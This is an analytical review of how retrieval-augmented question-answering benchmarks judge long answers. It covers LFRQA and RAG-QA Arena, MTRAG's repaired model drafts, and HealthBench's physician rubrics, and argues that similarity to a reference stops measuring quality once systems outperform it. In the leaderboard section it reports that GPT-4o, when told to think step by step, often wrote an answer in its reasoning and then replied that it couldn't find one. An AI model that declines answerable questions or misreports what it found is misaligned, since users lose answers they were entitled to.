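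The paper illustrates this with the question "why should a company go public?" and three documents. The first says that a company's value on the stock market can far exceed its cash flow, which benefits employees who hold shares or options. The second says that companies go public to raise money, either to invest in the business or to pay off existing shareholders, and that public shares are easy to buy and sell. The third says the reason is to "get money". The annotator's answer begins with a sentence citing the second and third documents, which says that a company goes public to raise money because its shares are easy to trade and it can issue new ones. A second sentence, citing the first document, adds that going public creates wealth for employees who own options or shares.

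After normalisation the written answer has 35 words and shares only "money" with the span "get money". Its token F1 against that span is 2 × 1 / (35 + 2), or 0.05. Its F1 would be only 0.11 even against a two-word span that it contains in full, such as "raise money".

The written answer has gaps too, since it leaves out both uses of the money that the second document names, investing in the business and paying off existing shareholders. Under the project's rules, an answer that omits clearly relevant information is incomplete, so a strict checker might have rejected the paper's showcase example.

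LFRQA has about 16,100 test questions and another 10,800 for development. These are the average lengths for the test questions:

| Subject | Spans per question | Words per span | Words in the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 2.6 | 2.4 | 30.0 |
| Recreation | 3.2 | 7.2 | 60.3 |
| Finance | 3.0 | 9.4 | 69.1 |
| Writing | 6.2 | 6.6 | 88.0 |
| Science | 5.3 | 7.8 | 92.0 |
| Lifestyle | 5.7 | 8.7 | 99.5 |
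| Technology | 6.0 | 8.7 | 99.7 |

In the six subjects that the annotators covered, the paragraphs are 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as all the spans combined, so about half or more of their words were added to connect or explain the spans. For the biomedical questions, the team used BioASQ's existing full-sentence answers without further annotation, and it dropped SearchQA, which had only short answers.

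About 65% of the written answers draw on two or more documents, and 4.9% draw on ten or more. Combining documents often means reconciling opinions, because much of the source text comes from forums. More than 200 questions in RobustQA have both a span beginning with "yes" and one beginning with "no".

On whether readers of English would understand "schadenfreude", RobustQA's spans include a yes, a no, and a remark that mostly anecdotal evidence suggests not. LFRQA's paragraph explains the word, states that most English-speaking adults wouldn't recognise it, and refers to "a consensus" that people don't generally understand it. The paragraph is easier to read than the spans, but if the consensus comes from the forum anecdotes, it sounds more certain than its evidence. The source of the consensus is unclear because the paper leaves a few spans out of its example.

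### Auditing the answers, and a trial with GPT-4

A separate team of linguists checked a random 10% of each batch. If fewer than 90% of the sampled answers were valid, the whole batch went back to the annotators, and this continued until a sample passed. An answer could fail for being incomplete, including irrelevant information, reading badly, or citing the wrong documents.

This rule allows up to a tenth of the answers in a batch to be invalid, and a worse batch can pass by luck. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the linguists would check 100, and the batch would pass about one time in ten if 15% of its answers were invalid.

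The paper doesn't state how long an answer took to write. The roughly 25,000 written answers outside biomedicine would have taken about 2,100 hours at CLAPNQ's five minutes a task, or about 6,200 at ASQA's 15 minutes. At $15 an hour, that is $31,000 to $94,000, not counting the linguists or the earlier work on the spans. The cost was probably nearer the upper figure, because these annotators often had several documents to read and wrote longer answers than CLAPNQ's.

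Before starting, Han and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the job instead. They gave a January 2024 version of GPT-4 the passages and spans for 100 questions and asked for a response of around 100 words that used every span and cited its sources. The linguists then compared GPT-4's answers with the human ones:

| Criterion | Human annotators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All the spans included | 90.8% | 75.3% |
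| Citations point to the right documents | 88.9% | 65.5% |
| Helpfulness | 48.1% | 35.2% |

The human answers won on all three, and the team concluded that human annotation was necessary. GPT-4 trailed most on citations, which readers of the final dataset never see. The helpfulness gap was smaller, at 13 points on 100 questions, and the linguists who judged it were the same kind of specialists who audited the human answers. The paper doesn't state whether they knew which answers were GPT-4's. The comparison also tested only one early-2024 model with one prompt, and current models might well match the annotators.

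### The reference as an opponent

Most of the scores described so far check a system's answer against the reference, but RAG-QA Arena compares the two directly. A model judge is given the question and two answers in random order, one from the system and one from LFRQA, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The system's score is its win rate against the LFRQA answers.

The judge, the same version of GPT-4, follows these rules in order:

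1. If only one answer is entirely truthful, prefer it.
2. If both contain something untruthful, prefer the one with less of it.
3. If both are truthful, prefer the one with more truthful or helpful information.
4. Otherwise, express no preference.

The prompt includes neither the documents nor the fact that one of the answers comes from people who read them. The judge has to rely on its own knowledge and on how convincing each answer seems, so a false detail that it doesn't recognise as false can count in a system's favour under the third rule. The Arena also doesn't measure whether a system used the passages it was given or answered from memory.

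The third rule puts short correct answers at a disadvantage. In one worked example in the judge's prompt, the question is about the difference between "publicly" and "publically". One answer correctly explains that the two are alternative spellings of the same word. The other also says which spelling is more common and gives some history, and the example marks it as better. Likewise, "to raise money" is a correct answer to the question about going public, but it would probably lose to the annotator's paragraph.

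Because the Arena compares each system only with a fixed opponent, it needs *K* comparisons per question for *K* systems, while comparing every pair of systems would need *K*(*K* − 1)/2. For the paper's 11 systems, that is 11 comparisons instead of 55. Running the judge on the full test set costs about $300 per system, or just under two cents a comparison, so evaluating all 11 costs about $3,300. Comparing every pair would cost about $16,500.

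Han and colleagues checked whether comparing each system only with LFRQA gives the same ranking as also comparing the systems with each other. They added comparisons between every pair of systems on 1,400 questions and calculated Elo ratings, which estimate each system's strength from its wins and losses. The Elo ranking matched the ranking by wins and ties against LFRQA, except that two neighbours, Llama 3 70B and Command R+, swapped places. This is reassuring, but some agreement was to be expected, because about 70% of the comparisons used for the Elo ratings were the same ones against LFRQA, and the same judge decided them all.

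### Seven hundred questions judged by people

To compare the two kinds of reference, the team took 100 questions from each subject. For RobustQA, they joined all the spans for a question into one answer, one per line. They compared this answer with the LFRQA paragraph and with answers that language models wrote from five retrieved passages of up to 100 words each. Three people judged each pair under nearly the same rules as the model judge, and the majority decided.

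| First answer | Second answer | People: first / second / tie | Model judge: first / second / tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined spans | LFRQA | 6.1 / 83.9 / 10.0 | 1.0 / 95.6 / 3.4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | Joined spans | 78.1 / 13.7 / 8.1 | 77.1 / 19.9 / 3.0 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | LFRQA | 29.9 / 59.1 / 11.0 | 32.0 / 63.1 / 4.9 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | LFRQA | 31.7 / 54.4 / 13.9 | 36.9 / 59.7 / 4.4 | 0.43 |
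| Llama 3 70B | LFRQA | 24.0 / 65.0 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 71.3 / 4.0 | 0.45 |

People clearly prefer the paragraphs to the joined spans, and they prefer GPT-4's answers to the spans but not to the paragraphs.

The kappa in the first row can't have been calculated from the percentages beside it. If people preferred LFRQA 83.9% of the time and the judge 95.6%, they could have agreed on at most 88.3% of the questions, and kappa couldn't exceed 0.40. The most likely explanation is that the percentages count each person's vote separately, since the paper calls them average human scores, while kappa uses the majority verdicts.

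In the last three rows, the kappas imply that the judge agreed with people on roughly 70% of individual questions. The paper calls this strong agreement, but by the usual conventions a kappa near 0.44 is moderate. Agreement was similar in other work on long answers, such as *LFQA-HP-1M*, where three model judges matched human preferences 68% to 69% of the time, as did logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. *RAG-QA Arena* doesn't report how often its three human judges agreed with each other, so it isn't clear how much better a model judge could do.

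The disagreements largely cancel out in the averages. If a tie counts as half a win, people score GPT-4 at 35.4 against LFRQA, Mixtral at 38.7 and Llama at 29.5. The model judge, GPT-4, gives them 34.5, 39.1 and 26.7, which ranks the three the same way, and it shows no sign of favouring its own answers. The team chose GPT-4 as judge because it had the highest correlation with people on these 700 questions, between 0.52 and 0.54. Mixtral was close behind, while GPT-4o reached only 0.43 to 0.46.

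### The leaderboard

The paper then scores 11 systems on all the test questions, again with five passages. The last column of the table shows each system's wins divided by the share of questions it answered, assuming that a reply of "I couldn't find an answer" never wins.

| System | Wins against LFRQA | Declined to answer | Wins among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 16.9% | 44% |
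| Mixtral 8x22B | 34.5% | 9.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.4% | 14.1% | 40% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 33.4% | 11.5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 32.8% | 8.9% | 36% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 28.9% | 15.8% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.5% | 18.5% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.7% | 25.7% | 29% |
| Command R+ | 21.1% | 14.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.4% | 12.6% | 23% |

Command R came last, winning or tying only 15.2% of its comparisons.

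Every question has an answer somewhere in the collection, so declining to answer after a failed search counts as a loss, just like a bad answer. The two Llama models had almost the same number of wins, but the larger one declined twice as often and did noticeably better when it answered.

GPT-4o's first place depends on a change to its prompt. The original prompt instructed every system to think step by step before answering, and GPT-4o declined 48.3% of the questions. In 16 of the 20 refusals that Han and colleagues examined, GPT-4o had written an answer in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't find one. They removed the instruction for GPT-4o only, which cut its refusals to 16.9%. The change fixed an obvious fault, but it also means that the top system had a different prompt from the others.

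Giving GPT-4o ten passages instead of five raised its win rate against LFRQA to 41.3%, the highest in the paper. LFRQA won 55.0% of the comparisons, and 3.7% were ties. GPT-4 Turbo won slightly less often, at 40.6%, but its wins and ties combined were slightly higher than GPT-4o's (45.4% to 45.0%). Han and colleagues take the 41.3% as evidence that the written answers are hard to beat. Some of the difficulty is that the systems had less information, since they saw at most ten short passages while the annotators saw every relevant document.

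### Thirty-word references and other easy opponents

GPT-4o won more than half its comparisons only in biomedicine, where the references average 30 words. The table lists the results by subject, from the shortest references to the longest. It also includes the 2023 paper's figures for how often the search's top five passages contained an answer and for the token F1 of Flan-T5 against the spans.

| Subject | Words in the reference | Search success | Flan-T5, F1 against spans | GPT-4o wins | Mixtral 8x22B wins |
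|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 30.0 | 61.3% | 47.0 | 52.9% | 37.0% |
| Recreation | 60.3 | 65.1% | 28.0 | 40.4% | 34.4% |
| Finance | 69.1 | 50.5% | 18.9 | 38.4% | 44.1% |
| Writing | 88.0 | 75.4% | 34.4 | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Science | 92.0 | 51.9% | 25.2 | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| Lifestyle | 99.5 | 69.1% | 28.5 | 25.1% | 21.3% |
| Technology | 99.7 | 50.8% | 24.6 | 35.6% | 33.9% |

Across the seven subjects, GPT-4o tends to win less often against longer references, with a correlation of −0.79 between reference length and win rate. The correlation for Mixtral 8x22B is only −0.33, and science is an exception for both models. The biomedical references differ from the others in more than length, because BioASQ's experts wrote them and most of the questions ask for a plain fact.

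Short references do seem easier to beat, since all 11 systems did better on the biomedical questions than overall. The difference was only a few points for most systems but 16 for GPT-4o. This may be partly because GPT-4o's prompt did not include the instruction to think first. Asked which virus the drug cidofovir is indicated for, GPT-4 Turbo replied in one sentence that it treats cytomegalovirus retinitis. GPT-4o gave the same fact and then listed other viruses the drug acts against. The reference is a 13-word sentence about cytomegalovirus. A rule that rewards more truthful information favors GPT-4o's reply, though the person asking needed only the first part.

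The biomedical questions also account for most of GPT-4o's lead. Without them, GPT-4o would win about 34.7% of its comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B would each win about 34.2%. The choice of reference for the biomedical questions therefore turned a near tie into a lead of more than two points.

The subjects that appear hard in the table also depend on whether answers are judged against spans or written answers. Outside biomedicine, Flan-T5's scores against the spans rank the subjects in the same order as search success, with writing highest, then lifestyle, and finance lowest. GPT-4o won least often against the written answers in writing and lifestyle, where the search worked best. It was probably not worst at the subjects for which it had the best passages.

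A better explanation is that having more spans raises a system's token F1 but lowers its win rate. Token F1 counts only the best match, so six spans give a system six chances. The LFRQA annotator, however, had to combine all six into one paragraph, which the system's answer then had to beat. Writing averages 6.2 spans per question and lifestyle 5.7, compared with 3.0 for finance. Technology is an exception for F1, which is low despite an average of 6.0 spans, perhaps because its search results were poor. Win rates are therefore useful for comparing systems within a subject, but they are a poor guide to which subject a system handles best.

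### A better answer is not necessarily a better yardstick

Han and colleagues argue from the 700-question study that LFRQA's answers make better references than RobustQA's. They reason that a reference should be at least as good as the answers judged against it. GPT-4's answers beat RobustQA's joined spans by 78.1% to 13.7% but lost to LFRQA's paragraphs by 59.1% to 29.9%, so only the paragraphs meet that standard.

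The study does show that the paragraphs are better answers, but the joined spans were an easy target. RobustQA treats each span as a separate answer, and nobody designed them to be read as a list. The rules also told judges to count information as untruthful if it lacked context or if the answer left a conflict unresolved, which describes many lists of fragments. The human judges' instructions even included a comparison of this kind as a worked example. A paragraph weighing up whether the UTF-16 text encoding is harmful faced a list of three conflicting fragments, and the example marked the paragraph as noticeably better. (In another example the list of fragments was slightly better, because it contained more information.)

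A reference that would make a bad answer can still be used to rank systems correctly. "1995" is a curt reply to a question about Michael Jordan, but a grader who looks only for the year can use it to separate right answers from wrong ones. A fairer test of the spans would have a model judge count how many of them an answer covers, as LongRecall does with reference facts. A study could then test the rankings by having people compare several systems directly, scoring the same systems against the spans and against the paragraphs, and seeing which scores come closer to the human ranking.

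Neither paper scores the same systems against both the spans and the written paragraphs, and their results can't be combined to do so. The 2023 paper by Han and colleagues scores two versions of a BERT-based extractive reader, two sizes of Atlas, and Flan-T5. The 2024 leaderboard has 11 chat models and none of those systems. In the 700-question study, human judges ranked Mixtral, GPT-4 and Llama in the same order as the model judge, but both compared the models' answers with the LFRQA paragraphs, so their agreement doesn't show whether spans would give the same ranking.

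There is one modest statistical argument for the paragraphs. In the model behind Elo ratings, a comparison reveals most about a system's strength when the outcome is uncertain. If *w* is the system's share of the comparisons that produced a winner, the information from each one is proportional to

w(1 − w)

GPT-4's *w* is 0.85 against the joined spans, so *w*(1 − *w*) is 0.13. Against LFRQA's paragraphs, *w* is 0.34 and *w*(1 − *w*) is 0.22. A thousand comparisons with the paragraphs therefore rank systems about as precisely as 1,750 with the joined spans. The extra precision doesn't make the ranking more valid, and 16,100 test questions are already enough to separate most systems. Any opponent of about the right strength, including another language model, would give the same advantage.

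### Systems that beat the written answers

The written answers soon became easier to beat. Contextual AI (2025), a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation systems, published four average scores on the Arena, all above 50. According to Singh's *Benchmarking Contextual RAG Agents*, the company used Amazon's published scoring code and counted each tie as half a win. The 2024 results for GPT-4o in the table count ties the same way.

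| System | Search | Score against LFRQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 paper | Five passages | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 paper | Ten passages | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Cohere, eight reranked passages | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | Cohere, eight reranked passages | 64.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cohere, eight reranked passages | 66.8 |
| Contextual AI's own system | Its own search, eight reranked passages | 71.2 |

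GPT-4o scored more than 21 points above its best result in the 2024 paper, with two fewer passages to read. Singh attributes the improvement over the paper's results mostly to better search, in which one model finds 100 passages and a second picks the best eight. The prompt and the version of GPT-4o may also have changed, so search might not explain the whole gain. Still, the gain supports the view that the 2024 systems lost to LFRQA partly because they lacked information that the annotators had.

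Padding probably doesn't explain these scores. Singh kept the answers to about 60 words, partly because model judges are known to favour long ones, while LFRQA's test answers average 77. However, the results come from a company comparing its own product with competitors, and its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only 4.4 points (the article calls it 5.4%). All four systems use models from 2024, and current ones would presumably win more often.

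Comparisons between separately published scores are less reliable, because each team chooses its own search settings. Rodriques and Skarlinski (2025), in *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*, report that a system for searching scientific literature scored 12.4% higher than its nearest competitor on 1,404 of the Arena's science questions. They say they couldn't determine Contextual AI's exact method, including how many passages it retrieved.

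Scores also depend on the size of the collection. PaperQA2 searched all 1.7 million science documents, which take around three hours to index. For a quick trial, Edison Scientific's *Measuring PaperQA2 with LFRQA* suggests using 1% of the documents and only the questions that refer to them. The search then has far fewer misleading passages to reject, so a score from the trial isn't comparable to one from the full collection.

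When systems beat the reference about two-thirds of the time, a higher win rate no longer means that a system's answers are closer to the human ones. The system may have included facts the annotator missed, or added claims the judge could not check. Evaluators can instead compare systems directly with each other, as *NodeRAG* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does with the Arena's questions. Without a fixed opponent, however, the number of comparisons again grows with the square of the number of systems.

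## MTRAG and HealthBench: references that models help to write or can match

By 2025, systems were winning most of their comparisons with LFRQA's paragraphs, so a human-written reference was no longer certain to be the better answer. IBM's *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) already used reference answers that a language model had drafted and a person had repaired.

### Repairing a live system's answers

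MTRAG tests retrieval-augmented generation in conversations, where a question may make sense only after earlier ones. Its 110 conversations average 7.7 turns (a turn is a question and its answer), which gives 842 tasks. In each task, a system sees the conversation so far and must answer the latest question. The documents are Wikipedia pages from CLAPNQ, finance posts from FiQA, US government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

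Annotators created the conversations by chatting with a working system. After each question, a search program called Elser fetched passages and the language model Mixtral 8x7B drafted an answer from them. The annotator replaced poor passages, edited the draft and asked the next question. The finished answer had to be relevant, natural, complete and faithful to the passages. Katsis and colleagues wanted questions that the system would struggle with, so they told annotators that good conversations contain answers that need repair.

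Annotators repaired the draft on 778 of the 842 turns (92%). Reviewers then read all 126 original conversations, rejected 16, mostly for incoherence or too little variety in the passages, and repaired 264 of the remaining answers, almost a third.

The repaired answers still keep much of Mixtral's drafts. Katsis and colleagues report an average ROUGE-L of 60.7 out of 100 between the drafts and the repaired answers, though their appendix gives 69.2 after the review. If draft and reference are equally long, the lower score means that a typical 97-word reference keeps about 59 of Mixtral's words in order. That score is also higher than the ROUGE-L of 49.6 between the answers of two ASQA annotators. Some of the overlap would occur even without a draft, because the model and the annotator used the same passages.

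### Two models against the repaired answers

To check the references, Katsis and colleagues had three annotators compare them with answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 152 questions that the passages answered at least in part. The annotators saw the unlabelled answers in random order, rated each from 1 to 4 on the four qualities above, and chose between the answers in each pair.

| Answer | Win rate | Human rating | Judge with reference | Overlap score |
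|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 59.3 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 3.6 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.4 | 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Katsis and colleagues call the reference "exceedingly preferred", which overstates a lead of about 12 points. The win rates sum to 154.5 instead of 150, so some ties probably counted as wins for both sides, as in the CLAPNQ comparison. If the two models did equally well against each other, each won about 44% of its comparisons with the reference. The references scored higher on faithfulness and completeness, while the models' answers were about as natural and relevant. The raters came from the pool of annotators who had repaired the references.

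The overlap score shows a much larger gap. It combines ROUGE-L and a BERTScore-type recall, both measured against the reference, with a similar precision score measured against the passages. GPT-4o's score is about half the reference's, though people rated GPT-4o's answers 3.6 and the references 3.8. Newer models have not closed the gap. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 666 tasks, reports an overlap score of 0.89 for the references and 0.46 for the best model.

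### How well automatic scores predict preference

Katsis and colleagues then calculated a weighted Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the human win rates:

| Score | Uses the reference | Correlation with win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median of four model judges | Yes | 0.33 |
| Overlap score | Yes | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness judge | No | 0.01 |
| Answer relevance | No | −0.03 |
| General quality judge | No | −0.17 |

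Even the best of these is weak. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in the human ranking. To see what that means for a single choice between two answers, suppose that the scores and the preferences both follow a bell curve. A Spearman correlation of *ρ* then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

and the score puts two answers in the same order as people with probability

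1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For the model judges this comes to 61%, and for the overlap score 58%. Guessing would get 50%.

The 0.33 may overstate agreement, because a judge that compares an answer with the reference will give the reference itself a nearly perfect mark, and people did prefer the references. Katsis and colleagues left the references out of a second analysis for this reason, but they don't mention leaving them out of this one. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, who won a contest built on MTRAG, add in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) that correlations look better when a study mixes very strong and very weak systems. Agreement could be lower among systems of similar quality, which are the ones people most need to rank.

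Using judges without a reference saves the work of writing one, but here these judges did no better than chance. The general quality judge favoured text written by models. The faithfulness judge did agree with the raters' marks for faithfulness, so it may be useful for that one quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that most model-computed scores for long answers had almost no relationship to which answers experts preferred, though citation scores did better. The scores generally agreed more closely with experts' ratings of individual qualities.

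### What drafting leaves in the references

Katsis and colleagues excluded Mixtral 8x7B from their tests because it had generated the drafts. The larger Mixtral 8x22B had an overlap score of 0.41, the second lowest of the nine models tested, so the drafts gave the Mixtral family no obvious advantage. The questions may even have put the larger model at a disadvantage, because annotators looked for ones that Mixtral 8x7B got wrong.

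The search program, Elser, is a clearer case. Its top five results contained 52% of the relevant passages, compared with 37% for the next best program. But annotators had mostly chosen the relevant passages from those that Elser showed them, and Katsis and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in its favour. Rosenthal and colleagues, who use the same method in *MTRAG-UN*, say that biases towards Elser, Mixtral and the small group of annotators are likely.

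A repaired draft can also contain mistakes that the annotator missed or introduced. One of MTRAG's own examples asks how many films the Marvel character Doctor Strange appears in. The reference wrongly lists *The Amazing Spider-Man*, which the passage describes as a comic book series, and omits a 1978 television film that another passage mentions and Llama's answer includes. Katsis and colleagues use the example to show models inventing things, and GPT-4o does name a sequel that appears in none of the passages.

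Bondarenko and colleagues had several language models check the contest's references against their passages, and found that a "notable fraction" were misleading or incorrect. One reference confused how long a cloud storage service keeps data with how long a chatbot service does. The researchers don't give a count. As contestants, they had some interest in finding fault with the references, though they had already won.

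The alternative is to collect human annotations without a language model, as the organisers of a 2025 report-writing contest did to avoid bias, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026). Their worry is reasonable. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reports that some people gave up their own judgment when a model disagreed, and that those with less expertise were more likely to adopt the model's view.

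### When a better answer scores lower

The Doctor Strange reference shows what overlap score an answer gets when it improves on the reference. This example uses only the reference's list of live-action titles, which has ten words after normalisation. ROUGE-L is 2*L*/(*n* + *g*), as before.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| "Doctor Strange, Thor: Ragnarok, Avengers: Infinity War and The Amazing Spider-Man" (the reference) | 1.00 |
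| The same list without *Thor: Ragnarok* | 0.89 |
| The same list with *The Amazing Spider-Man* replaced by "the 1978 film Dr. Strange" | 0.73 |

The second answer keeps the mistake and leaves out a film, yet it scores higher than the third, which corrects the mistake. Under the formula, an answer gets full marks only if it is identical to the reference, so any change lowers the score, even one that improves on the reference. Correcting a word removes a match, adding a missing fact makes the answer longer, and cutting an irrelevant phrase shortens the shared sequence.

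Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference does little harm while people write better answers than any system, because a system that improves usually moves closer to the reference. Once a system's answers are better than the reference, further improvement moves them away from it, and the highest score goes to the system that best imitates the weaker answer. Span scoring had the same fault. A sentence containing "1995" lost marks for differing from the reference, just as a paragraph more accurate than the annotator's loses marks here.

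Machine translation systems began to match human references earlier. At WMT, an annual translation conference, people mark errors in both the human references and the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. For English to German, the two references came sixth and ninth out of 19. Depending on the languages, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error.

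Kim and colleagues also deliberately put errors into references, for instance by swapping one person's name for another's. Even the two best metrics scored a translation higher against the corrupted reference than the clean one in 23% and 27% of cases. Swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems, and eight reversals would give a Kendall's tau of 0.56 between the clean and corrupted rankings. In summarisation, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries but reference-based metrics tended to score them lower.

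A model judge can repeat the fault if it relies too heavily on the reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave models a deliberately wrong solution to use when marking students' work. The models gave some correct answers almost no marks because those answers differed from the wrong solution. They still ranked answers fairly well, though Gemini's rank correlation with human marks fell from 0.85 to 0.74.

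The effect is smaller when the judge has more information. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) replaced fragmentary reference answers to puzzles with more complete ones and regraded the same outputs. The models' ranking stayed the same, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points. The judge could also see the full accepted answer from the puzzle's website, which made up for most of the bad references.

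### HealthBench: a checklist instead of an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies against criteria instead of a single reference answer. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion describes something a good reply should include or avoid and is worth between −10 and 10 points. The criteria for one conversation form its rubric.

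*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of these rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. The median rubric had 12 criteria. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria to fit a single conversation each, and the rest were shared among conversations. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion separately.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, a Chinese benchmark of online medical consultations, use the same approach and set out the calculation:

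score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Scores below 0 count as 0. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 6 for asking about other medicines and 4 for explaining the likely cause, and takes away 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. A reply that does the first two but recommends the drug scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20, or 0.40. Two replies with no wording in common can both score 1, and a reply better than any the physicians would have written loses no points for differing from theirs.

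Rubrics can also catch false additions, which ASQA's recovery check and LongRecall ignore, but only those their writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions and wrote new criteria for each type of error. The new criteria often caught the errors they named. But one, for failing to ask the patient for more information, also applied to about 45% of the original answers, so it was no use for finding inserted errors. Like a reference answer, a rubric also gives no credit for a good point that nobody listed.

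Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion is a matter of judgment too. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.71, measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). *MeditronFO* (2026) puts physicians' agreement with one another at 0.67, slightly below their agreement with the open model Gemma 4 31B (0.70). Graders of similar accuracy can still differ in strictness. On one part of HealthBench, Gemma scored a model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had, so scores from different graders aren't comparable.

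### Clinicians' answers and models' answers

Models and professionals can be compared on equal terms when there is no reference answer to imitate. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 clinicians in Kenya on 507 medical cases written by nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

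| Quality | Clinicians | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Little risk of serious harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The clinicians scored lower on nine of the eleven qualities, even though the team had removed 231 of their answers for being poor or incomplete. Overlap with the clinicians' answers would therefore have been a poor measure of quality for any of the five models. At $3.35 each, the 5,107 answers the clinicians wrote for the full dataset would have cost about $17,000 in labour, while a model's answer cost less than two cents.

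The result doesn't extend to all doctors, though. More than half the clinicians had less than a year's experience, and they wrote by hand in 10 to 15 minutes per case. The raters may also have recognised the models' style despite the blinding.

MedRealMM shows how much working conditions affect the quality of doctors' answers. Its 5,620 cases come from a Chinese internet hospital where doctors have roughly 20 seconds to reply, and many cases depend on photographs that patients uploaded. On a sample of 200 cases, the doctors' original replies scored 50.33 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 50.66. Physicians who had plenty of time and could look things up scored 60.07. On the full set, the original replies outscored every model because they incurred fewer penalties, although two Claude models met more of the positive criteria.

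The drafting problem from MTRAG applies here too. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the first version of each rubric using the doctor's original reply, and physicians revised it over three rounds. The model and the doctor, who nearly tied, therefore both influenced the criteria. The physicians who had extra time hadn't seen the rubrics for the cases they answered, so their ten-point lead is more convincing than the near tie.

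Evidence is mixed on whether a model's help improves an expert's answer. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* summarises two randomised trials. In one, access to a model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the model working alone outperformed them by 16%. In the other, specialists preferred cardiologists' heart assessments made with a model's help in 46.7% of comparisons, and those made without it in 32.7%. Having an expert correct a model's draft therefore doesn't guarantee a reference better than the draft.

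### Updating references or removing them

Bondarenko and colleagues suggest having current models check old references and flag possible mistakes, while taking care not to add the models' own biases. They also want systems and judges to follow the same written guidelines, for instance on whether an answer may use outside knowledge. The extra Doctor Strange film in GPT-4o's answer is real, so whether it counts as an error depends on whether the guidelines allow outside knowledge.

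Choosing a different reference can change a ranking even if both references are sound. *References Matter* (2025) found that rankings of summarisation systems under ROUGE and similar scores depended strongly on whose summary was the reference. Rankings were steadier under scores that compare meaning.

Translation researchers have tried two other fixes, which Kim and colleagues review. One method, RESUME, subtracts a baseline for the reference's quality from the score, so that a translation can earn credit for surpassing the reference. Other metrics drop the reference and compare the translation directly with the original text. Neither approach has consistently outperformed scoring against references. Scoring without a reference is harder in question answering, because a question, unlike a text to be translated, doesn't contain the content of the answer. A judge without a reference needs good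 passages or its own knowledge of the subject.
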